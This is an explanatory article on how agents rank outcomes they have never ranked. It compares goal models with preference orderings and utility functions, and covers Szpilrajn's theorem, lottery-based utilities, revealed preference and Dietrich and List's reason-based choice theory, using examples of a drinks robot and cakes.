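# How agents rank outcomes they have never ranked: goal models and fixed preference orderings

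## What is a goal model, and how does it differ from a preference ordering?

A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A goal model is an agent's internal representation of how it wants things to be, from which the agent can derive rankings. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, has long used orderings and utility functions, which represent orderings with numbers. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposed goal models as a better way than utility functions to understand the goals of intelligent agents. In this literature, "agent" covers people, animals, robots and software.

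The difference matters when an agent meets an outcome it has never considered. An agent that has only ranked the outcomes it knows has no ranking for the new one, while one with some representation of its goal may be able to work out where the new outcome belongs.

### Orderings and utility functions

An outcome is a way things could turn out that an agent can rank against others. Suppose a robot can bring coffee, tea or water to people in an office. It ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, and that ranking is its complete preference ordering.

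The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) begins its history of the formal study of such rankings with a 1957 book by the logician Sören Halldén. The basic comparisons are "better than", "equally as good as" and "at least as good as", and the rules govern how they relate. If coffee is better than tea, then tea is not better than coffee, and if tea is also better than water, then coffee is better than water. Rules of this kind don't explain why coffee ranks first.

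Many applications also require completeness, which means that of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. According to a separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesian decision theory relies on completeness, but in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. Completeness is always relative to a set of outcomes. The robot's ordering is complete over coffee, tea and water, but orange juice is unranked because the ordering doesn't include it. If the robot had compared juice with tea and found them equally good, juice would be ranked, in a tie with tea.

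A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. *Values*, a page from an online introduction to agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), explains why an ordering alone is often not enough. Suppose an agent can go left, which leaves the world as it is, or right, which leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. Knowing that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad does not settle the choice, because the agent also needs to know whether the chance of the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one. The usual method is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, calls a preference ordinal when only the order matters and cardinal when the magnitudes matter too.

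In theory, a utility function ranks every outcome, because it assigns a number to any state of the world. In practice, an agent needs some way to produce those numbers. *Values* treats the utility function as an idealisation and doubts that most things one could call agents have a genuine one. If the robot has only a list of three drinks with a number beside each, the list gives it no way to rank a fourth.

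An observer can watch the robot choose for a month and write down "coffee, tea, water" without knowing how it works inside. This ordering describes the robot's behaviour, and the robot may not store any ordering. So an outcome can be missing from the observer's record even though the robot has all it needs to rank it.

### Ngo's definition

Ngo uses "goal model" to mean the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be rather than how the agent thinks it is. A world model is the agent's internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. According to *World model*, a companion page to *Values*, its purpose is to let the agent predict the outcomes of actions it could take. The robot's world model might include that the left-hand button fills a cup with coffee and that a cup left standing for twenty minutes goes cold.

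World models have strong theoretical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to goal-directed tasks of several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their result does not establish that a capable agent also holds a model of how it would like the environment to be, so Ngo's proposal cannot rely on it.

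The proposal draws on predictive processing, a family of theories that treats both beliefs and goals as generative models, which produce predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. This appeals to Ngo because it makes beliefs and goals the same kind of thing, so it makes sense to talk about the distance between them and about moving from one towards the other. The robot's world model has an empty cup on the desk and its goal model has a full one, which gives the robot a gap to close. Utilities of 0 for the empty cup and 10 for the full one rate the two states but don't describe how they differ.

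Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because Ngo does not claim to know what a world model is. Predictive processing defines it as a generative model over observations. Ngo thinks this definition is true but misses the point, like defining a parliament as a generative model over laws. That definition leaves out the interesting part, which is the disagreement and bargaining that lead to the laws. Ngo suspects that a world model also consists of many smaller, partial models that are consistent in some places and conflict in others, and that the real question is how they produce a single prediction. One possible answer is the probabilistic dependency graph, a kind of network whose nodes may contradict one another. It produces a single prediction by finding the probability distribution that minimizes overall inconsistency. Ngo finds this promising but distrusts any global measure of inconsistency,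 and would rather have most conflicts settled locally.

The definition places goal models in a category but doesn't specify how to build one or how to use one to rank outcomes. Ngo's slogan for the difference is that utility functions are "global but shallow" while goal models are "local but deep".

The idea that preferences derive from something more basic is much older than the term "goal model". In 1963, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest only on the agent's taste, from extrinsic preferences, which the agent holds for a reason. A logical model of extrinsic preferences needs a second layer for the reasons, which may be priorities, values or properties of the objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work on such "two-layer" structures as a major focus of the past two decades. Economists have built similar models. Krautwurm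 and Wichardt (2026), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, derive a person's specific preferences from terminal goals, which are fundamental objectives, through instrumental goals, which are simpler intermediate steps. Someone whose terminal goal is to finish a night shift awake might adopt "get more caffeine" as an instrumental goal and therefore prefer coffee to tea.

The discussion so far uses "goal" in a richer sense than the simplest one in AI. *Agent Design Space* uses the simpler sense, in which a goal is a proposition that should be true at the end or stay true throughout. For example, the robot should deliver a cup of coffee and a banana to Sam, and make no mess on the way. Such a goal sorts outcomes into successes and failures. If the goal is "coffee arrives", tea and water both fail, and neither ranks above the other. A goal model has to make finer distinctions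 to replace a preference ordering.

### The table and the program

A commenter on Ngo's post compared a preference ordering to a table of inputs and outputs, and a goal model to the program that produces the table.

The comparison draws on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's reference, the object it picks out, and its sense, the way it picks out that object. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but one picks it out as the bright thing in the morning sky and the other as the bright thing in the evening sky. A computer program's source code is like the sense, and the lookup table that would result from running the code on every valid input is like the reference. Two programs can have the same table but quite different code.

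Going from program to table is a matter of running the program. Going from table to program is guesswork, because many programs fit. And a program can accept an input that nobody has yet given it, while a table that someone has filled in for three drinks has three rows. (The full table, for every valid input, would of course have a row for every drink. It is usually hypothetical, as the commenter notes, since no one has run the program on everything.)

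An agent with a goal model may not have a rank for every outcome. The commenter says that one can "sometimes" get a preference ordering from the model, at least for the limited domain in which the agent wants to act. Otherwise, one gets an approximate or partial ordering, because any real agent has limited computing power. One can also get a set of equivalent utility functions, which use different numbers but lead to the same choices, as when caffeine is measured in grams or milligrams.

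### Coffee, tea, water and decaf

Suppose the drinks robot's ranking comes from the goal "more caffeine". A cup of coffee has 95 mg, tea has 47 mg and water has none, so coffee comes first, tea second and water last. Suppose instead that the goal is "stronger taste". On a scale from 0 to 10, coffee scores 9, tea 5 and water 0, so the ranking is the same.

Then the office buys decaf coffee, which has 3 mg of caffeine and a taste of 8.

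| Drink | Caffeine (mg) | Taste (0–10) | Rank by caffeine | Rank by taste | Rank in the stored ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 95 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea | 47 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Decaf | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | none |

Decaf falls between tea and water under the caffeine goal, and between coffee and tea under the taste goal. A robot that stores only "coffee, tea, water" can't rank it. Both of the four-drink rankings are extensions of the stored one, meaning larger orderings that agree with the old ordering on the old outcomes and also rank the new one. They disagree about whether decaf beats tea, and the robot can't tell from the stored ranking which is right for it, because that depends on what produced the ranking.

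The two goals can lead to different choices even among familiar drinks when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the amounts in the table are utilities and a faulty machine gives coffee or water with equal probability. The gamble is worth 47.5 by caffeine, slightly more than a guaranteed cup of tea at 47, but only 4.5 by taste, less than the tea at 5. An observer who offered the robot this choice could learn something about its goal that the ranking alone does not show.

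"More caffeine" is a goal model only in a thin sense. It is a function of one simple feature, the kind Ngo gives as a central example of a utility function. It is enough here, though, because the robot computes the ranking from a description of the drink instead of looking it up. That is true wherever the rule comes from and however complicated it is.

### Two ways of being unranked

Decaf was a new combination of caffeine content and strength of taste, but the robot already had concepts for both, so it could describe decaf. It had not yet ranked decaf, and it could use either goal to do so.

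A robot may be able to describe an outcome and still be unable to rank it. Under the caffeine goal, it can easily rank a 60 mg caffeine patch, worn on the arm, between coffee and tea. It can't yet rank the patch under the taste goal, even though it understands what a patch is, because nobody has decided whether a patch has a taste of 0, the same as water, or no taste value at all.

An outcome can also be unranked because the agent lacks the concepts to describe it. Suppose the robot has a cruder world model that identifies drinks only by the button that dispenses them: "coffee", "tea" or "water". The model's ontology, the set of concepts and states that make it up, doesn't include caffeine. If someone refills the coffee tank with decaf, the robot still counts the drink as coffee and ranks it first. A missing concept may therefore lead an agent to make a confident mistake without noticing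 a gap in its ranking.

A goal model gives no automatic protection here, since an agent has to specify what it wants in terms of its own world model, which *Values* points out is typically a much reduced and probably lossy picture of the world. A program that sorts drinks by milligrams is useless to a robot that has no concept of a milligram. Acquiring a new concept can also cause problems, because if an agent's goal refers to states or objects in its ontology and the agent then replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals. The commenter on Ngo's post thinks a goal model is better equipped than an ordering to resolve such a crisis.

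## Why does an ordering of known outcomes not place a new one?

An ordering of known outcomes doesn't place a new one because the new outcome could go anywhere without changing the order of the others. The drinks robot ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, and that ranking would hold whether it put decaf first, second, third or last.

The same holds for any strict ordering (one without ties). If it contains n outcomes, a new one could go at the top, at the bottom or in any of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours, which makes n + 1 places. If the agent allows ties, the new outcome could also tie with any of the n old ones, which brings the total to 2n + 1, or seven for decaf.

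A second new outcome can go in any of n + 2 places, because the ordering is now one longer, and a third can go in any of n + 3. So k new outcomes can join an ordering of n old ones in (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + k) ways, which equals (n + k)!/n!. With ten old outcomes and five new ones, there are 11 × 12 × 13 × 14 × 15 = 360,360 possible rankings. All of them agree with the original on all 45 pairs of old outcomes.

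Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, but has never ranked decaf. The rules of preference can't narrow down where decaf belongs. Transitivity implies that the agent prefers coffee to water, but it can't rank decaf without a premise about decaf, and the old ordering contains none.

Once the agent has one such premise, it can use the old ordering to narrow down where the new outcome belongs. If the robot learns that decaf is worse than tea, transitivity also puts decaf below coffee. Decaf must then go either just above or just below water, and comparing those two shows which. An agent that starts in the middle of its ordering and halves the remaining range each time can place a new outcome among 1,023 old ones with ten comparisons. In the worst case, placing the five new outcomes above takes at least 19 comparisons, because 18 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 262,144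 of the 360,360 possible rankings.

The agent could also adopt a default, such as putting every unfamiliar outcome last. That would give decaf a rank, but the default is a rule added to the ordering. Another agent with the same ordering could just as well put unfamiliar outcomes first.

### Szpilrajn's theorem

A partial order ranks some pairs of outcomes and may leave others unranked, as long as its comparisons are transitive and never form a cycle. Adding decaf, still unranked, to the robot's old ordering of three drinks gives a partial order over four, with three pairs ranked and the three that include decaf unranked. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order extends to a complete one. An agent can therefore fill the gaps in its ordering without changing any existing comparison.

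The proof for a finite set starts with any unranked pair, x and y, and places x above y. Transitivity then requires everything at or above x to go above everything at or below y. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require y to be at or above x already, in which case the pair would have been ranked. Repeating this step eventually ranks every pair.

For infinite sets this procedure may never finish, and the general proof uses the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. Economists usually need a version for orderings with ties. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014) state this version for preferences in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, and Zeller and Stevens (2025) give a machine-checked proof of it in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*.

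The proof also shows why the theorem doesn't determine which completion an agent should adopt. At each step, putting y above x would have worked equally well. So completions differ on every unranked pair, and the only comparisons they all share are those already in the partial order.

Dushnik and Miller's *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) built on this result. It represents a partial order by several complete orders and keeps only the comparisons that all of them share. The smallest number of complete orders needed is the partial order's dimension. For the drinks, the dimension is two. One ranking puts decaf first and the other puts it last, but both keep coffee, tea and water in the usual order, so they share all the old comparisons and none that involve decaf.

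### Utilities and lotteries

Utilities that only represent the robot's order don't help, because a list of numbers for three drinks has none for decaf.

Numerical utilities can carry more information than an ordering. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how the ordinalists, who wanted to give up utility as a numerical magnitude, threatened the principle of maximising expected utility. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of its utilities. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

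Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. Its four axioms require an agent's preferences over lotteries to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

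The utilities come from comparisons. The scale is arbitrary, so we can give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. We then offer the robot a choice between tea and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise. If the robot is indifferent when p is 0.5, tea has a utility of 0.5.

When decaf arrives, the same procedure works. If the robot is indifferent between decaf and a lottery with a 20% chance of coffee and an 80% chance of water, decaf has a utility of 0.2. If the robot prefers decaf to coffee, the lottery has to use decaf as its top prize. When coffee is exactly as good as an 80% chance of decaf and a 20% chance of water, decaf has a utility of 1.25. Once the robot has placed decaf between coffee and water, seven choices that each halve the remaining range are enough to find decaf's utility to within a hundredth.

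Each of these methods starts with a new choice that involves decaf, and the old utilities can't replace that choice. Whatever number we assign to decaf, ranking all the new lotteries by expected utility gives preferences that satisfy all four axioms and agree with every old preference. Decaf's utility could therefore be any real number, whereas the ordering left it four possible places.

As with the faulty coffee machine, the exact utility affects choices under uncertainty. A robot that gives decaf a utility of 0.4 prefers decaf to a gamble with a 25% chance of coffee and a 75% chance of water, but a robot that gives it 0.1 prefers the gamble.

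The completeness axiom doesn't determine where decaf ranks either. It requires the agent to have some preference between decaf and each lottery, but it doesn't restrict which preference. The robot's old preferences were already complete over lotteries of coffee, tea and water.

Once the robot has learned from one new comparison that decaf has a utility of 0.2, the axioms let it rank all of the infinitely many lotteries that mix decaf with the old drinks.

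### The predictive problem

An observer who knows only the agent's ordering faces the same difficulty. Classical choice theory explains people's choices by ascribing to them a preference relation over the options. An observer who infers those preferences from past choices can predict future choices only if the preferences already rank the options on offer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, call this the theory's "predictive problem".

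The observer can therefore make only two kinds of prediction. If a menu is repeated, the observer can predict the same choice, but a record of past choices would be enough for that. The ordering is more useful when a new menu contains only old options. An observer who has seen someone choose an apple over a banana, and a banana over a coconut, can predict that the person will choose an apple over a coconut. But if the menu is an apple and a pear, and the person has never chosen from a menu that included a pear, the observer can't predict the choice.

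Dietrich and List contrast choice theory with sciences such as astronomy, which uses past observations to predict future eclipses. In choice theory, what is observed and what is predicted are often the same function, which lists what the agent chooses from each menu. They trace this problem to how little information the classical theory uses. It usually treats options as primitives, with no internal structure. If "apple", "pear" and "bicycle" are only labels, a pear is no more like an apple than a bicycle is. Their solution is to model agents as ranking combinations of properties instead.

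As with the drinks robot, the new outcome's ranking may be missing only from the observer's record. For example, someone who has never seen a pear may know at first sight whether they prefer it to an apple.

### An ordering over every possible world

A defender of orderings could object that these examples start with too small a set of outcomes. Much of the formal theory, including *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016), starts with a universal set of alternatives and a preference relation that is complete over it. If that set contains every possible world, meaning every complete way things could turn out, then the relation already ranked worlds with decaf before the robot had ever considered decaf.

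This definition is workable, but an agent couldn't be built that way. Suppose outcomes differ in just twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether a drink is hot and whether it is sweet. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A ranking of that many outcomes still fits in about 2.4 megabytes, but sorting them by comparing pairs can take more than 19 million comparisons. At one comparison per second, day and night, that is over seven months of work.

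Both the storage and the number of comparisons more than double with each further property. With 100 properties there are about 1.3 × 10^30 outcomes, and no computer or brain could hold a ranking of them. (Covering every world also requires a list of all the properties that worlds can have, and an agent can't list a property for which it has no concept.)

So a finite agent has to store a rule. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that attach weights to statements. An outcome's utility is the sum of the weights of the statements that are true of it. If "hot and caffeinated" has a weight of 4 and "not sweet" has a weight of 7, an unsweetened hot coffee has a utility of 11 and an unsweetened iced coffee has a utility of 7. With one weight for each of the twenty properties, an agent stores twenty numbers and can calculate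 the utility of any of the million outcomes.

Some sets of preferences have no such short rule. Uckelman and colleagues prove that each utility function has exactly one set of weights if the statements can join properties only with "and" and cannot use "not". Twenty properties allow 1,048,576 such statements, including an empty one that is true of everything, so there are as many possible weights as outcomes. If the utilities follow no pattern, the rule may need all of those weights and be as long as the table it replaces. Other notations can shorten some of these tables, but none can shorten them all, because there are far more tables than short rules.

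A rule with one weight per property is short because it is additive, meaning that each property adds a fixed amount of value whatever the other properties are. Three properties, each present or absent, make eight outcomes. These have 40,320 possible strict rankings, and additive weights can produce only 96 of them. Because the rule excludes nearly all rankings before the agent has compared any outcomes, it can rank an outcome that the agent has never compared with another.

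A defender of preference orderings can accept this account of the mechanism and still treat the ordering as more basic than the rule that generates it. On that view, a rule is a compressed ordering, much as the formula n² is a compressed table of squares. What an agent wants depends on its full ordering, so two robots with quite different programs want the same things if their programs rank all possible outcomes alike. The view can also explain how a robot that wants caffeine differs from one that wants taste, since their full orderings rank decaf differently.

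Dietrich and List argue that two explanations of the same observed choices are not equivalent, because one may keep working in new situations where the other fails. An explanation with no basis in the agent's psychology is more likely to fail, since it matched the past choices only by coincidence. This is a good argument for studying the rule behind the ordering if one wants to make predictions. It doesn't show that the rule is more fundamental, because a defender of fixed orderings can describe the two explanations as two different full orderings that agree on the choices observed so far.

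The storage argument supports the narrower conclusion that a finite agent doesn't rank a new outcome in a large space by looking it up in a complete list. If the agent has a full ordering at all, that ordering follows from what the agent stores. Telling the robot that decaf already had a rank doesn't give it a way to find out what that rank was.

### Bundles that nobody has bought

Economists predict how consumers will rank combinations of goods they have never bought, and Dietrich and List acknowledge this as a partial exception to the predictive problem. The method, revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they buy at different prices.

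Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and cake. In week 1, coffee costs $1 a cup and cake costs $2 a slice, and the shopper spends $12 on 4 cups and 4 slices. In week 2, coffee costs $3 and cake costs $1, and the shopper spends $8 on 1 cup and 5 slices. The shopper could have bought any other combination costing up to $12 in week 1, so 4 cups and 4 slices must be at least as good for the shopper as any of those.

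If more is always better, an observer can also infer that some bundles are strictly worse than the week 1 purchase. A bundle of 8 cups and 1 slice cost $10 in week 1, and the remaining $2 would have paid for another slice. The shopper passed over the larger bundle of 8 cups and 2 slices, so the smaller one must be strictly worse than what the shopper bought. The table applies this reasoning to four bundles that the shopper never bought.

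| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 | Compared with 4 cups and 4 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cups, 5 slices | $15 | $20 | Better |
| 8 cups, 1 slice | $10 | $25 | Worse |
| 0 cups, 7 slices | $14 | $7 | Worse |
| 9 cups, 2 slices | $13 | $29 | Unranked |

The third bundle was too expensive in week 1, so that week's purchase reveals nothing about it directly. In week 2, however, it cost less than the 1 cup and 5 slices that the shopper bought, so it is worse than that bundle. The bundle of 1 cup and 5 slices cost only $11 in week 1, so it is worse than 4 cups and 4 slices. By transitivity, the third bundle is also worse than 4 cups and 4 slices.

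Revealed preference can also put bounds on quantities, such as the number of cups of coffee that, with 5 slices of cake, would be exactly as good as 4 cups and 4 slices. With fewer than 2 cups, the bundle would have cost less than $12 in week 1, so it is worse. With 4 cups, it has as much coffee and more cake, so it is better. If preferences change smoothly with quantity, the number is at least 2 and less than 4, but the two purchases can't narrow it further.

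This kind of reasoning is consistent when no chain of purchases leads from a bundle back to itself with a strict preference along the way. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases meets this condition exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains them. (Concave means that the utility of the average of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities.) Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

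The predictions still depend on assumptions about the space of goods. Nishimura and colleagues show that if the only requirements are that utility is continuous and that more is better, an observer can recover exactly the comparisons that follow from chains like those above. One permissible utility function puts the bundle of 9 cups and 2 slices above the week 1 purchase, and another puts it below.

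Stronger assumptions make it possible to rank more bundles. Suppose the shopper had also bought 8 cups and 2 slices in another week, at week 1 prices and for the same $12. If preferences are convex, as concave utility implies, then 6 cups and 3 slices, halfway between the two purchases, must be as good as either one. No purchase supports this. Nishimura and colleagues point out that convexity can also be wrong. When bundles are payments that depend on circumstances, such as $10 if it rains and $2 if it doesn't, assuming convexity excludes people who like taking risks.

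Nishimura and colleagues explain that without the assumption that more is better, or some other order on the alternatives, every possible set of purchases would pass Afriat's test, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. The shopper's 5 cups and 5 slices would lose their place in the table, and "worse" would weaken to "no better". Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem needs no structure on the options, but without any structure it makes no sense to ask whether preferences are increasing or continuous.

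Whether goods come in whole units matters too. If the shopper had 50 cents left over and nothing cost less than a dollar, a cheaper bundle would not have to be worse than the one bought. Polisson and Quah (2013), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, show that the usual condition still holds if the consumer is cost-efficient. The consumer will be cost-efficient if they can buy some good outside the study in any quantity.

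Now suppose the shop starts selling orange juice. An observer can treat the earlier purchases as containing zero glasses of juice, and if more is better, adding a glass to 4 cups of coffee and 4 slices of cake improves the bundle. But the observer can't tell from those purchases whether the shopper would give up a cup of coffee for a glass of juice. The observer can use them to rank some new combinations of coffee and cake because the shopper was already choosing amounts of both, but juice adds a new dimension to the choice.

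Economists often place new products in a space of characteristics instead. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, applies revealed preference to a survey about the Southern Appalachian Mountains, where years of acid precipitation have damaged the ecosystems. Residents chose between programmes that would improve the health of streams, forests and bird populations at various costs. Banzhaf assumes that utility is continuous, that people prefer more of each improvement and more money, and that preferences are convex. Under these assumptions, the average household's willingness to pay for a given set of improvements is between $44 and $210.

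A mixed logit model, a standard alternative, gives a single figure of $49 because it also assumes a formula for utility and particular probability distributions for people's tastes and for the part of their choices that the characteristics don't explain. In models with such a random component, adding a new product always increases expected utility, even if the product is worse than an existing one in every characteristic. Banzhaf's approach needed no random component for 97% of the survey observations. The choices fit its weaker assumptions well, but those assumptions leave a range whose top is almost five times its bottom.

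## How do preferences over properties rank a new outcome?

An agent with preferences over properties can rank a new outcome by checking which properties it has and where the agent already ranks that combination. Suppose a customer judges cakes only by whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy, and a baker offers her a beetroot loaf, a kind of cake she has never seen. If the loaf is healthy but not sweet, she can rank it alongside the other healthy cakes that aren't sweet.

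Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, turned this idea into a formal theory, which they later used to address the predictive problem. The theory can easily rank the beetroot loaf, but it can't always rank an outcome that combines familiar properties for the first time.

### From properties to a ranking

In the theory, a property is a feature that an outcome has or lacks, and an agent focuses on only some properties when it forms its preferences. A shopper choosing a yoghurt may care whether it is low in fat and ignore whether its label has an even number of letters. The properties the agent focuses on are "motivationally salient", and their set, M, is the agent's motivational state. This state can change. Someone who has had gallstones may start caring whether food is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

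The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. To compare two outcomes, x and y, we take the salient properties of each and check which combination ranks higher:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

Here ≽ means "at least as good as" for the agent, and ≥ is the weighing relation.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. The agent's weighing relation ranks {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty combination. How the agent ranks the cakes depends on which properties are salient.

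| Salient properties | Ranking of the four cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | Both > only healthy > only sweet > neither |
| Sweet | Both = only sweet > only healthy = neither |
| Healthy | Both = only healthy > only sweet = neither |
| None | All four tie |

When only sweetness is salient, the cake that is healthy but not sweet has no salient properties, so it ties with the cake that is neither sweet nor healthy. One weighing relation therefore produces four different preference orderings.

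When the beetroot loaf is added, an ordering of the four cakes leaves nine possible places for it, including ties. But if sweetness and healthiness are both salient, the loaf's combination is {healthy}, which the weighing relation already ranks. The loaf is therefore level with the cake that is only healthy, below the one that is both sweet and healthy, and above the one that is only sweet.

Few people find all healthy, unsweetened cakes equally good, so that last tie may look implausible. If the customer prefers the beetroot loaf to another such cake, she must care about something else, such as texture, that is missing from our list of her salient properties.

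### The two axioms

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences have this structure exactly when they satisfy two axioms. (The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing just the properties they share.)

1. If two outcomes have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient, but neither of two outcomes has any of the added properties, the agent's preference between those outcomes doesn't change.

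The axioms let a ranking of two cakes carry over to two others. Suppose that in one state, cake x has the salient combination A and cake y has B, and that in another state, two different cakes, x′ and y′, have A and B. We can remove from each state every property that the other lacks. The properties in A and B belong to both states, so all four cakes keep their salient properties. Neither preference changes, by the second axiom. Both pairs are now in the same state, where x and x′ have A, and y and y′ have B. By the first axiom, the agent must rank x against y just as it ranks x′ against y′. A single ranking of A against B is therefore enough for every such pair, including pairs of cakes that don't exist yet.

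Dietrich and List (2013) discuss an apparent counterexample to the second axiom in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he now prefers the organic restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so according to the axiom the new property shouldn't have changed his ranking. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, whether the food is sophisticated, became salient at the same time, and the organic restaurant has it. This is plausible, but a defender could protect the axiom from almost any counterexample by finding another property that became salient.

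### Characteristics and attributes

The idea that people value things for their properties has a long history in economics. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, first published in 1966), Kelvin Lancaster assumed that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers have preferences over the characteristics, not the goods. On this view, a new breakfast cereal can be a new mixture of sugar, fibre and crunch that shoppers already know how to value separately. Banzhaf's survey about the Southern Appalachian Mountains takes a similar approach to environmental programmes.

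Decision analysts developed a related method, multi-attribute utility theory. An attribute is a scale, such as profit in thousands of dollars, that measures how far an outcome achieves an objective. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) explains how an analyst first checks general assumptions about the decision maker's preferences, which determine the form of the utility function, and then asks the decision maker questions to find the numbers in it. The analyst can then calculate the utility of any combination of attribute levels, including combinations the questions didn't cover.

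Keeney describes an early application by Yntema and Klem, who asked 20 experienced US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing in various conditions. The conditions differed in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and fuel remaining at touchdown (15 to 250 gallons). For each pilot, the formula needed three functions, one per attribute, and eight constants. Yntema and Klem then gave each pilot 40 pairs of conditions to choose between, compared the choices with those the formula implied, and concluded that the results were satisfactory.

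In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards Dietrich and List's theory as multi-attribute utility theory under a new name, except that it lets the relevant attributes, which are fixed in the standard method, vary from one situation to the next. Schwarz likes the older method and does not object to this part of the theory.

### Three ways to predict a choice

In their later work, Dietrich and List let properties depend on the situation as well as the option. For example, "chocolate is available" is a property of a fruit basket, and "not the last of its kind" is a property that an apple can have in one basket and lack in another.

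One of their characters, Polite Pauline, avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Offered one big banana and two small apples, she takes an apple. If someone adds a second big banana, neither banana is the last one, so she takes a banana. Her new ranking of the fruits doesn't extend her old one, because the original banana now ranks above the apples. But her ranking of combinations of properties hasn't changed. She still puts {big, polite} above {small, polite}, and {small, polite} above {big}.

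To predict a choice, the observer first explains the recorded choices with a weighing relation and a rule for which properties are salient in which situations. Dietrich and List define three predictors, which differ in how closely a new situation must resemble the recorded ones.

For example, an observer might record that a customer in a quiet bakery chose a round, healthy cake over a round, sweet one. The observer explains the choice by saying that sweetness and health are salient and shape isn't.

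The cautious predictor makes a prediction only when the options in a new situation have exactly the same combinations of properties as those in a recorded one. It compares every property on the observer's list, salient or not. It can predict what the customer will do in another quiet bakery with different round cakes, one healthy and one sweet, but not if the cakes are square.

The semi-courageous predictor ignores non-salient differences in the options, so it can make predictions about square cakes. But the situation itself must have the same properties as one already recorded. If music is playing and the observer has only seen the customer choose in silence, this predictor makes no prediction.

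The courageous predictor also ignores properties of the situation that, according to the record, make no difference to what the agent cares about. It predicts that the customer will choose the healthy cake with or without music.

Dietrich and List prove conditions under which each predictor is accurate.

| Predictor | What must match a recorded situation | Sufficient condition for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
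| Cautious | All properties of the options and the situation | Some explanation of this kind fits all the agent's choices, old and new |
| Semi-courageous | The salient properties of the options, and all properties of the situation | The observer's own explanation can be extended to the new choices |
| Courageous | The salient properties of the options, and the properties of the situation known to affect what is salient | The observer's explanation can be extended, and no further properties of the situation affect what is salient |

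The cautious predictor can be accurate even if the observer has misidentified what the agent cares about, because it only repeats choices between the same combinations. The other two predictors depend on the observer's explanation being right.

Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, shows how the courageous predictor can fail. Coco takes any fruit from a basket without chocolate. If the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest fruits. An observer who has only seen him choose from chocolate-free baskets will conclude that he doesn't care about size. When a basket with a chocolate-covered pear arrives, the cautious and semi-courageous predictors make no prediction, since no recorded basket contained chocolate. The courageous predictor treats the chocolate as irrelevant and wrongly predicts that Coco is equally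 likely to accept any fruit.

A larger and more varied record reduces this risk. Dietrich and List point out that an observer who has never seen an agent choose when luxury goods were on offer can't tell from the record whether luxury goods change what the agent cares about.

All three predictors also require that the menu, described by its salient properties, match one in the record. Dietrich and List mention a broader version that requires only that the weighing relation rank some combination of properties on the menu at least as high as all the others. If an agent has chosen a healthy cake over a sweet one and a sweet one over a plain one, and we assume the weighing relation is transitive, this version can predict that the agent will choose a healthy cake over a plain one.

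### A combination that the agent has never ranked

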